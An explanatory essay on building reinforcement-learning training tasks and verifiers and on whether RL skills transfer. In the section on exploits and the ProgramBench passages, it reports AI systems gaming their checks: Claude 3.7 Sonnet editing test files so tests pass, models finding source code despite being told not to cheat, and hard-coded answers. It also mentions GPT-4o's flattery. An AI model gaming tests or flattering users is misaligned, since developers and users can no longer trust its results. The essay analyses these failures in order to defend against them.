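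### Changing the rubric during training

A developer can revise a flawed rubric during training. If reports fill up with disclaimers, for example, the developer can add a penalty for irrelevant warnings. Chen and colleagues used this approach in DR Tulu, a 2025 project that trained a model to write research reports. Their system looks for new forms of reward hacking as they appear and writes rules that penalize them.

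Writing a rubric after reading the policy's latest responses has an advantage over writing it beforehand, because the developer doesn't have to predict the policy's mistakes. When Gunjal and colleagues removed all the pitfalls from their machine-written rubrics, the trained model's HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that useful pitfalls are hard to write because the writer has to predict the model's most common or serious mistakes.

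Some evidence also suggests that giving more weight to things to avoid would help. HealthBench's rubrics put 22.5% of their weight there, compared with 8.6% in the rubrics used for training. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the trained and untrained models on HealthBench questions, the panel's verdicts with and without the rubric agreed 58.5% of the time, compared with 27.8% with the training rubrics. The questions also differed, so the balance of weights may explain only part of the improvement. Mahmoud and colleagues propose changing the weights and updating rubrics during training, but they didn't test either.

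Revising a rubric works only if someone notices the problem. If the same model judges the responses and searches for reward hacking, the search may miss the errors that the judge missed. CHERRL, another project in the survey by Chen and colleagues, gives judges known biases so that researchers can see when a policy starts to exploit them. Researchers could use this to test whether a system for revising rubrics finds a problem before the policy has learned to depend on it.

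Each revision also changes what a score means. The same report might earn 0.91 under the old warehouse rubric and 0.75 under a new one. As with varied simulator settings, the developer needs to use the same rubric version for every attempt in a GRPO group. To compare policies from before and after a revision, the developer needs a set of cases and a marking method that both stay fixed throughout training.

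## Building tasks backwards from a known answer

A builder can avoid needing a rubric by choosing the answer first and then making a problem with that answer. For example, a builder who starts with 89 and 97 can quickly multiply them to get 8,633. Finding the two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes much longer, but the builder already knows them. Forecasting questions made from news and many simulated office tasks also start from a known result.

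Even when the answer is known, the builder still has to make sure that the model can recover it from what is left, and that no other answer fits equally well.

### Breaking software and asking for the repair

Good software comes with tests that it passes. Changing the code so that a test fails creates a repair task, and a program can check the repair by running the existing tests. The agent receives the broken code and a description of the problem. In *SWE-Hub* (2026), a model writes this description as a user's complaint that gives the symptoms but not the cause.

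In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of creating bugs. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 access to 128 software projects and asked it either to introduce a bug or to add a feature without breaking anything. The feature requests produced accidental bugs whenever the new feature made an existing test fail. These were harder to repair, with Claude Sonnet 4 fixing 41.4% of them compared with 54.6% of the deliberate ones.

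The accidental bugs resembled human bugs more closely in kind, but the changes behind them were larger, touching 4.2 files on average, compared with 1.3 for deliberate bugs and 1.2 for the real ones in SWE-bench Verified. They were still better for training. A model that learned by imitating successful repairs did 2% better with accidental bugs than with other sets, using about half as many examples. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on the new bugs with reinforcement learning solved 52.4% of SWE-bench Verified.

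Accidental bugs also leave an easy way to cheat. An agent could pass all the old tests by deleting the new feature, so the builder should add a test that checks the feature still works.

A mistake in machine-learning code may make the trained model less accurate without causing any test to fail. *BuggyMLE* (2026) therefore keeps a planted change only if it alters the model's measured performance, then identifies which of the edits caused the drop, since some may be harmless.

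### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

A builder can also take away all of the code and ask for a replacement. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026), in *ProgramBench*, did this with 200 open-source programs, including the database SQLite and the video tool FFmpeg:

1. An agent compiles the program.
2. It runs the program on many inputs and turns the outputs into tests. It discards any test that the original doesn't pass every time, or that a dummy program passes.
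3. It removes the source code and leaves the working program and its user documentation.
4. The model being tested writes its own version in any language, and the hidden tests compare the two programs' behaviour.

The model can run the original program any number of times to check how its rebuilt version should behave in a given case. At the benchmark's release in May 2026, none of nine models had fully rebuilt any program. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks.

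Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* sets similar tasks, but shows the model some of the tests and allows much longer runs. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Its version passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks.

A model can look up an answer that already exists. When *ProgramBench* gave four models internet access and told them not to cheat, a panel of AI judges flagged three of them for cheating on 20% to 36% of tasks, mostly for finding the source code. Cutting off internet access prevents this, but a model may still remember code from its training. Epoch AI reports that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorized, and failed to rebuild others that they did show signs of having memorized. Memory therefore doesn't explain most of the results,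 though it may have helped.

Yang, Bao and colleagues (2026) used the idea to create training data in *ProgramGym*. They built 1,648 environments from 30,459 candidate projects and trained Qwen3.8-27B to imitate recorded attempts. The share of *ProgramBench* tests it passed rose from 34.9% to 42.8%. They also wrote a workflow that makes the model explore, write and review in separate sessions. With the workflow, the model passed 55.7% without this training and 56.3% with it, a gain of only 0.6 points. The training may mostly have taught working habits that the workflow also supplies.

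*From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) gives the agent a written specification and tests the code's internal parts. It notes that a correct program can fail because it uses different names from those the tests expect, a problem that comparing behaviour avoids.

### Hiding a passage of expert text

Most expert knowledge is in prose that no program can run. *Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5 to remove an important step from a text and write plausible wrong replacements. The model being trained has to pick the original step.

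One passage describes someone who filled a computer directory with files whose names were chosen to collide in its index. The operation failed after only 61 files. The missing sentence states that an attacker who shares the directory can stop a victim from creating a file whose name is known in advance. One wrong option states that the attacker can block any file, even in private directories.

They first considered having the model write the missing passage, with another model as judge. But a model that had already had a lot of reinforcement learning tended to ignore the gap and solve the whole problem. It failed every attempt on over 83% of the mathematics tasks, so GRPO had no learning signal from those tasks. When the model instead chose from three options, most tasks were too easy, because it could look for flaws in the wrong options without working out the missing step. With nine options,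 over 70% of tasks produced a mixture of successes and failures. The model can still eliminate options, especially when the wrong ones make exaggerated claims, as the one about private directories does.

The method produced more than 700,000 tasks in mathematics, code and science. Lu and colleagues tested them on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had stopped improving on its existing training data. More training on the old data lowered the model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 71.7 to 70.4, while adding the new tasks raised it to 73.8. Most of the benchmarks weren't multiple-choice, so the model had learned more than how to pick an option.

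The evidence from cybersecurity is weaker. After 100 updates on 180,000 tasks made from web pages, the model's average over three benchmarks rose from 74.6 to 79.0. More than three-quarters of that gain came from one multiple-choice test.

The hidden passage may also be wrong, since it counts as the answer only because someone wrote it. *From Unverifiable Domain Text to Cross-Lingual RLVR via Code-Switched Task Synthesis* (2026) uses a program to confirm that the removed words occur in the passage, which catches invented quotations but not errors in the passage itself. Worked mathematics solutions are safer material, and *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (2025) hides single formulas in them.

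### Chaining facts into a search question

To make a search question, a builder starts with a fact and replaces each name with a clue that takes another search to resolve. For example, the builder might start with the fact that Jørn Utzon was born in Copenhagen, replace his name with "the architect of the Sydney Opera House", and then replace the building's name with "the opera house that Queen Elizabeth II opened in 1973". The finished question asks where that architect was born, and the verifier only has to check the answer for "Copenhagen".

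Builders make such questions harder by blurring the clues, which can make a second answer correct. If the question mentions only "a performing arts building that the Queen opened in the 1970s", it also fits the National Theatre in London, whose architect, Denys Lasdun, was born in London. An agent that found him would answer correctly but score 0. The builder started from Utzon and had no reason to think of Lasdun, so someone needs to search forwards from the finished question for other answers that fit.

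### Generating puzzles from a program

A program can create both the answer and the question. For example, it might pick 7 vans and 4 lorries at random, give each van 3 pallets and each lorry 10, and ask how many of each there are if 11 vehicles carry 61 pallets. A new random number gives a new puzzle, and adding types of vehicle makes it harder. Kang and colleagues built their customer-service environments the same way, with each random number producing a customer, a set of records and the correct final database.

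Generators can produce endless puzzles, but the puzzles may all train the same few skills. Lu and colleagues note that people have to design each generator and have struggled to build more than a few hundred. They compared their own data with RLVE, using about the same amount of computing for each. RLVE is a 2025 set of generators that adjust the difficulty to the model. It was very effective for mathematics but improved science results by only 0.62 points, compared with 3.48 for their masked texts. A short program can't easily generate the facts of medicine or economics.

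### Rewarding reasoning that makes a known text more likely

Multiple choice is awkward for a whole chapter of a novel, which could continue in countless acceptable ways. Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, instead used the real next chapter as a reference and rewarded the model for planning in a way that made that chapter more probable:

1. The policy reads an outline of the story, a summary so far, notes on the main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It reasons about them and writes a detailed plan.
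2. A frozen copy of the model calculates how probable the real chapter is with the plan and without it.
3. The more the plan raises that probability, the higher the reward.

Let y be the real chapter, T its length in tokens, x the story information and a the plan. The average gain per token is a difference of log-probabilities:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{T}\left[\log p(y \mid x, a) - \log p(y \mid x)\right]$$

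The paper expresses this as a percentage fall in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts each token:

$$I = 100\left(1 - e^{-\Delta}\right)$$

Suppose a chapter has 2,000 tokens, with an average log-probability of −2.50 per token without the plan and −2.48 with it. Then Δ is 0.02 and the improvement I is about 1.98%. The reward is 0 for an improvement below 0.05%, 0.5 from there to 1%, 0.9 from 1% to 2%, and 1 above that, so this plan gets 0.9. Over 2,000 tokens, a gain of 0.02 per token makes the whole chapter about 2 × 10¹⁷ times more probable.

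Gurung and Lapata trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 1,004 chapters from 22 recent books. People who worked in creative writing preferred chapters written from the trained model's plans to chapters written without a plan 76.5% of the time, and to chapters written from an untrained model's plans 64.7% of the time. Each comparison had only 20 judgements. The percentages fit splits of 13 to 4 and 11 to 6, with three ties left out, and chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 11 to 6 about a third of the time. The result is encouraging for planning in general but doesn't establish that the training helped. The reward had a correlation of 0.33 with people's preferences, so it is a rough guide to quality.

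This kind of reward may favour the conventional answer. Suppose two characters have quarrelled, the synopsis doesn't reveal the outcome, and characters in this position make up in 80% of the training books. If a plan earns 0.9 when it matches the book and 0 when it doesn't, a plan where they make up earns 0.72 on average and one where they part earns 0.18. Training would favour making up even if most editors would find parting more interesting. In the retailer example, a reward based on consultants' past reports would favour whatever consultants usually recommend.

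The story experiment didn't show this effect. People judged the trained model's chapters more creative than those based on an untrained model's plans in 70.6% of comparisons, and word variety hardly changed. But the main events were already fixed in the synopsis, so the model had less room to choose a conventional plot.

### Models that write their own problems

All these methods need a supply of good software, texts or facts. In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) gave a model only a topic, such as algebra word problems. The model acts as a proposer, which writes a question, and as a solver, which tries to answer it several times. Since the correct answer is unknown, the method uses the solver's most common answer instead. The solver gets a reward of 1 for agreeing with the majority, and the proposer gets a reward of 1 if the solver's answers are neither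 all the same nor all different.

For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, accuracy rose from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication and from 44% to 60% on linear equations. Some of the improvement came from learning to format answers correctly, since a reward for formatting alone raised the equation score to 55.3%. The equation test also had only 100 questions, and the researchers reported each run's best test score, which inflates the results. Training the proposer to ask harder questions added little on multiplication, where the score reached 93.4% without it.

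Agreement can't replace the ground truth when the model tends to make the same mistake each time. One of the paper's examples is 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. The solver calculates the division as about 3.69, keeps only the 3 and answers 235 instead of about 235.69.

Suppose the solver drops the fraction in 60% of its attempts and is right in the other 40%. In a group of four, the wrong answer wins the vote 48% of the time and the right one 18%, with ties in the rest. When the vote is three to one for the wrong answer, GRPO gives each wrong attempt an advantage of 0.58 and the correct one −1.73. Training makes the mistake more common, which makes it more likely to win the next vote. Once every attempt gives the same wrong answer, the model stops learning from the question and keeps making the mistake. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't correct errors of this kind without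 outside information.

For programming, the proposer writes five tests with each problem, and the solver's reward is the share of tests its program passes. This is better than a vote if the tests are right, but wrong tests can make an agent perform worse. In *ExecCritic* (2026), an agent repairing software solved 61.2% of SWE-bench Verified without extra tests, 57.3% with tests from an untrained model and 65.3% with tests from the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests guided the repairs and didn't set a training reward, but a wrong test misleads an agent in both cases. After training both the test writer and the repairer, the researchers reached 72.6%.

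Another remedy is to let the model invent problems only within material that already includes a way to check answers. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), a model creates repair tasks by removing parts of a real project. The project's tests must pass before the removal and must cover every file the removal alters, so the answer no longer depends on a vote.

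### What the builder has already decided

A task built backwards is hard because the model has to find something that was deliberately hidden. If the task is to explain late deliveries and the planted cause is one carrier, the answer is obvious once the model finds that carrier. A decision about a second warehouse can remain hard even when nothing is hidden, because the owner could have every figure and still not know the value of faster deliveries.

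The builder has also decided what the problem is. An agent that trains only on broken software learns that there is always something to repair, and it may start trying to fix code that works. Mixing in projects with no planted fault would discourage this, but it wouldn't teach the agent to notice when a working program does something nobody needs.

Rebuilding a program gives the model more choices, including the language and the structure, but the tests compare only behaviour. In *ProgramBench*, models tended to put everything in one large file with long functions, unlike the human originals, and the tests did not penalise this. Training on such tests would not discourage code that is hard for people to maintain. The gains in *ProgramGym* are in matching behaviour and may not make a model better at design.

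Gurung and Lapata's experiment comes closest to open-ended work, because people judged whole chapters that could have developed in many ways. But the model received a synopsis of what would happen next, so it was trained to develop events that an author had already chosen, without having to decide, as a novelist does, which events are worth a chapter.

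## Testing whether the manufactured check stands for the real task

A model can be very good at finding a planted cause of late deliveries and still give the retailer's owner poor advice about a second warehouse. To test whether the check measures what the owner wants, a developer has to use it to score answers to real requests and compare those scores with the judgement of people who know the business.

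### Comparing the check with experts

Suppose a developer wants to train a model on a rubric for business reports. The test could run like this:

1. Draw 100 requests at random from those that shop owners have really made. Choosing requests that suit the rubric would make it look better than it is.
2. Have the untrained model write two reports for each request, and score all 200 with the rubric.
3. Give the reports to at least two experts in random order, without the rubric or its scores, and ask how useful each report would be to the owner.
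4. For each request, subtract the second report's rubric score from the first's. Do the same with the experts' average marks, then calculate the correlation between the two sets of differences.
5. Train the model and repeat the test on new requests. Mix in reports from the untrained model, so that the experts don't know which model wrote which.
6. Find the requests where the trained model's rubric score is higher and the experts' mark isn't, and read those reports. Have the experts also mark some of the highest-scoring reports, because training will produce more like them.

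The subtraction corrects for some requests being easier than others. Suppose two reports on an easy request get rubric scores of 8 and 9 and expert marks of 9 and 8, while two reports on a hard request get rubric scores of 2 and 3 and expert marks of 3 and 2. Across all four reports the correlation is 0.95, yet the rubric gives the worse report the higher score on both requests. GRPO compares only attempts at the same request, so training on this rubric would make the reports worse.

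Noise in the experts' marks may also cause a low correlation. If two experts' marks correlate at 0.6 and their errors are independent, even a perfect check would correlate at only about 0.77 (the square root of 0.6) with one expert's marks, and about 0.87 with the average of the two. Sample size matters less at this stage. With 100 requests, a measured correlation of 0.3 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.11 to 0.47, which is wide but well below 0.9.

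Experts can also share a bias, which blind marking won't remove. Patel and Kourabi (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the well-known flattery of OpenAI's GPT-4o partly to training on users' preferences. An owner who already wants the second warehouse may prefer the report that recommends it. Where the results of past decisions are known, the developer should also compare the experts' marks with those results.

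Forecasting rewards and simulated accounts don't score the report, so the developer needs to take several versions of the model and compare their scores on the check with their average marks from the experts, much as Kadian and colleagues compared nine robot policies.

### What a weak correlation costs

Suppose the model writes 100 reports on one request and the owner receives the one with the highest rubric score. Let C be a report's score and V its true value to the owner, both measured in standard deviations from the average. If the two are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve, and V rises with C along a straight line) with correlation r, a report with score C has an average value of rC. The highest of 100 scores is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so

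$$\mathbb{E}[V_{\text{chosen}}] = r\,\mathbb{E}[\max(C_1,\dots,C_{100})] \approx 2.51\,r$$

The chosen report is 2.26 standard deviations better than average at r = 0.9, but only 0.75 better at r = 0.3. Choosing from three attempts with the stronger check would give as good a report as choosing from 100 with the weaker one.

The formula assumes that the relationship between score and value holds all the way up. An exploit breaks it. Suppose one report in 1,000 contains a trick that puts its score 6 standard deviations above the mean, while its value is 2 below. The table gives the average value of the chosen report:

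| Reports written | r = 0.3 | r = 0.9 | r = 0.9, plus the rare trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 1.38 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 2.26 | 1.85 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 2.92 | −0.19 |

With 1,000 reports, the trick turns up 63% of the time and wins whenever it does, so the owner ends up with something worse than an average report. The developer would probably not expect this, because a test on 200 reports would contain no example of the trick about 82% of the time, and would suggest a gain of 2.92.

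Training on the check is riskier than using it to pick the best report from a larger set, because each update makes reports like the winner more likely. A trick that starts in one report in 1,000 can end up in most of them, and then the check's scores stop correlating with performance on the real task.

The correlation can also fall even if the model learns no tricks. Early training removes the obviously bad reports, and the check may be much worse at ranking the ones that remain. If training halves the spread of scores without otherwise changing how they relate to the real task, a correlation of 0.9 drops to about 0.72, and one of 0.3 to about 0.16. A developer who keeps using the figure from before training will therefore expect too much from the next round.

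### Exploits in training environments

Patel and Kourabi describe a robot arm that had to put a red block on top of a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm got the reward by flipping the block upside down instead of stacking it. They argue that engineers often discover such faults only after the agent has, and that language models are harder to protect from them because they have so many possible actions.

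An outside evaluator found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited the test file so that every test passed, when its job was to write code that passed the original tests. Anthropic had identified and partly corrected the problem, but the behaviour was still visible in the released model. Patel and Kourabi report that for Claude 4, Anthropic improved the environments, made the reward signals clearer and monitored training for cheating, and that reward hacking fell significantly.

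Each repair blocks only some ways of cheating. A verifier that restores the original tests before marking would defeat an agent that edits them, but an agent could still write code that recognizes the tested inputs and returns the expected answers. One researcher told Barber and Denain that a model may search the web for a published solution. It may also find the fix in later versions of the software stored in the same project. Neither deleting those versions nor cutting off web access would block both methods.

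Their interviewees also mention that a program can pass tests without being well designed, as *ProgramBench* showed. Stopping all the cheating wouldn't fix this weakness, so a developer would still need step 6 to notice it.

Barber and Denain report that models had become less prone to reward hacking over the previous year, but that it remained a top concern. One founder said that checking a grader against reward hacking takes "many many iterations".

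### Whether variety produces general competence

No single check would have to stand for the real task if training on enough different tasks made a model competent at nearly everything. But if developers have to train each skill separately, the supply of good training environments will limit how quickly AI takes on new work. Much of the dispute over when AI will be able to do most office jobs is about which of these views is right.

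In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue for training on a wide variety of tasks. Before GPT-3, developers trained a language model on general text and then adjusted it for each task. GPT-3 could do many tasks from a few examples because it had learned from so much varied text. Barnett et al. think reinforcement learning is still at the earlier stage, producing skills that fail outside the training tasks, and that practice across thousands of environments will bring the same change. For training tasks, they favour having models rebuild existing software.

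The three write for Mechanize, so they have a financial interest in selling environments, but they doubt that rebuilding software would lead to full automation of work. They also expect that models trained this way could still be poor at high-level management.

They estimate that DeepSeek-R1 trained on problems that would take a person six years of continuous work, and that matching the budgets for training on text would take about 10,000 years' worth. If each task took a person eight hours, that would be about 11 million tasks. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly quoted $200 to $2,000 per task, so the total cost would be $2.2 billion to $22 billion. The upper figure exceeds the roughly $19 billion that they give as OpenAI's projected spending on research computing in 2026. Generated tasks would cost far less, but Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*,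 argue against relying on them because they're less varied and models learn less from them.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel says he thinks developers' own behaviour is evidence against models' general competence. Developers pay for environments that teach a model to use a browser or build a financial model in Excel, whereas people don't need to rehearse every program they might use. He argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that if they won't, human-level AI isn't close. His example is a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a certain kind of cell. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily learn this. But the next laboratory prepares its slides differently, so the model would need more training to work there.

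The choice he offers is too stark, since a model that learns moderately well on the job would still benefit from starting with some skills. He grants this for common tools such as browsers, but his argument relies more on knowledge specific to one company. One reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast essay suggests that the varied environments might themselves teach a model to learn.

The Dwarkesh Podcast's later essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* argues, as Karpathy did, that models improve quickly only at tasks they can restart and repeat. A thousand agents can attempt one coding task in identical copies of a project, but Amazon would detect and block them if they all tried the same checkout. Nobody can replay an election or a court case with one decision changed. The essay leaves open whether training on replayable tasks will carry over to tasks that can't be replayed,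 though it credits such training with producing agents that can orient themselves in an unfamiliar problem and try another approach when one fails.

The two sides don't divide clearly by financial interest. Dwarkesh Patel is an investor in Mechanize, and a company that sells environments could profit whichever view is right, since buyers would have to buy each skill separately if skills don't transfer.

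### How much a pass or fail can teach

The Oxford researcher Toby Ord has a more technical reason to expect narrow skills. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) sets out his estimate of how much information each kind of training supplies. For most of its training on text, a model can gain about 3 bits from each token. A verdict of pass or fail comes only at the end of an attempt. If the model passes with probability p, the verdict carries

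$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. This is highest at p = 0.5, where it is 1 bit. At one success in 64, near the lowest rate that Barber and Denain's interviewees would accept, it is about 0.12 bits. An attempt of 10,000 tokens therefore supplies at most 0.0001 bits per token, and one of a million tokens at most a millionth of a bit.

Ord guesses that reinforcement learning greatly improves a model on the tasks it is trained on but adds little elsewhere. He points to DeepMind's early game-playing systems, in which training on one Atari game usually interfered with learning another. But a language model has already had broad training before reinforcement learning begins, which those systems lacked.

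He also lists reasons why the calculation may matter less than it seems. It gives an upper limit, and a model may learn less than that from text. Partial credit, such as a rubric score or a Brier reward, can carry more than 1 bit. Some information is also worth far more than the rest. The exact wording of a hasty website comment is of little use, but a habit such as checking a result before submitting it might take very little information to learn and help with almost any task.

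Karpathy's account of 2025 gives some support to that last possibility. In a passage quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2025), he writes that models trained on mathematics and code puzzles developed problem-solving strategies on their own, such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations. Outside such puzzles, OpenAI's o3 could work out where a photograph was taken by zooming in and reasoning about the details, which Patel and Kourabi say OpenAI hadn't explicitly trained it to do. However, a founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well than others.

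### Whether better environments would speed things up

Ryan Greenblatt's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), published by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, disputes a narrower claim, that progress will jump once developers replace today's poor environments with good ones. Greenblatt argues that better environments already drove much of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, so the trend includes their effect and further improvements will mostly keep it going. If the trend is naively extended, then within about three years of his writing AI will complete half of the self-contained, easily checked tasks that take a professional a month. But he expects AI's ability on easily checked tasks to be ahead of its usefulness in real work.

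In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt expects some gain from AI systems that build environments for other AI systems, but sees no reason for a sudden jump, because models will help people build mediocre environments long before they can build excellent ones alone. A reader of the post asks whether a month-long task needs a month-long environment, and whether any simulation could capture work with real people over that time. The post doesn't answer these questions, and its forecast for month-long tasks covers only self-contained ones.

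A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* describes this gap on a software team. Developers may try each new model on a major upgrade of their tools, which is hard to do but easy to see has succeeded. They still don't trust any model with the central business logic, where a poor choice can quietly corrupt the records years later.

### Results on broad kinds of work

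SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* (January 2026) credits the major gains of the preceding months to more compute for reinforcement learning. Its best example is OpenAI, which it says built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, the improvement came from later training. This doesn't show which skills OpenAI trained directly and which improved as a side effect. Tests on many kinds of work give a better idea of how broad the improvement was.

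GDPval, a set of tasks from OpenAI, covers 44 occupations. One task is to produce a touring band's stage plan on a single page. The instructions specify where the drummer's speaker goes and in which direction to number the speakers. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranks models by blind comparisons of their finished work. On a leaderboard that includes models released in November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest score, 1,866 points, but is effectively tied with Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1,856, because the margins of error are about 25 points.

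These are Elo ratings, as used in chess, so the gap between two ratings predicts how often one model beats the other. A lead of 150 points means winning about 70% of comparisons, according to Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks* (2026). By the same formula, Opus 5.5 should beat DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose rating is fixed at 1,600, about 82% of the time. The ratings compare models only with one another, so they can't show whether an employer would accept the work. In GDPval's separate comparisons with industry experts, the best model's work won or tied about 74% of the time.

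The Remote Labor Index is much harder for models. Its 240 real freelance projects span 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis, and represent over 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours each, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the score is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). The best score rose from 2.5% at the launch in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, according to Import AI (2026). The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* attributes the 16.1% score to Claude Fable 5 and reports 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

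The best agent went from about 6 acceptable projects to about 39 in nine months, but still failed on five out of six. Both sides of the dispute can cite this result, because progress was rapid across unusually varied work, but a model that could pick up any digital job as a person does would not fail so often.

High scores would not settle the matter either. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed both tests and found that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. They expect progress on the tests to go with real usefulness, but not to show that AI can take over a whole profession. For the stage plan, for example, someone had already decided everything except how to draw it, while the warehouse owner's request leaves most of those decisions to the adviser.

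Dwarkesh Patel singled out computer use as a skill that was slow to improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model leads in computer use, browsing and professional work. Even if independent tests confirm this, it wouldn't refute Patel, because he expected rapid progress once AI could build good copies of websites to practise on.

### Why outsiders can't settle it

Developers don't publish their training mixtures. If Claude Fable 5 completes an animation project, it may have applied a general ability to plan and correct its work, or Anthropic may have trained it on hundreds of animation tasks, and the score would be the same either way. Keeping a benchmark's projects secret doesn't solve this problem, because a developer can buy similar ones.

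An experiment could separate the two explanations. A developer would choose one kind of work, such as video editing, and remove everything like it from the training environments. It would train one copy of a model on the remaining environments and another on the full set, with the same amount of computing, and have people judge both on real editing projects. The share of the improvement that survives the removal is

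$$\text{transfer ratio} = \frac{\text{score without editing tasks}-\text{score before training}}{\text{score with editing tasks}-\text{score before training}}$$

If the model completes 5% of the projects before training, 11% after training without editing tasks and 25% after training with them, the gains are 6 and 20 percentage points, and the ratio is 0.3. Repeating this with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 other environments would test the central claim. Barnett and colleagues' argument implies that the ratio should rise as the variety of environments grows, while Dwarkesh Patel's implies that it should stay low. Agent World Model gives some support to Barnett and colleagues, because it reports gains as the number of environments rises from 10 to 526, but it covers only agents that use software tools and tests them mostly on similar tasks. The full experiment requires control over everything the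 model has practised, which only developers currently have.
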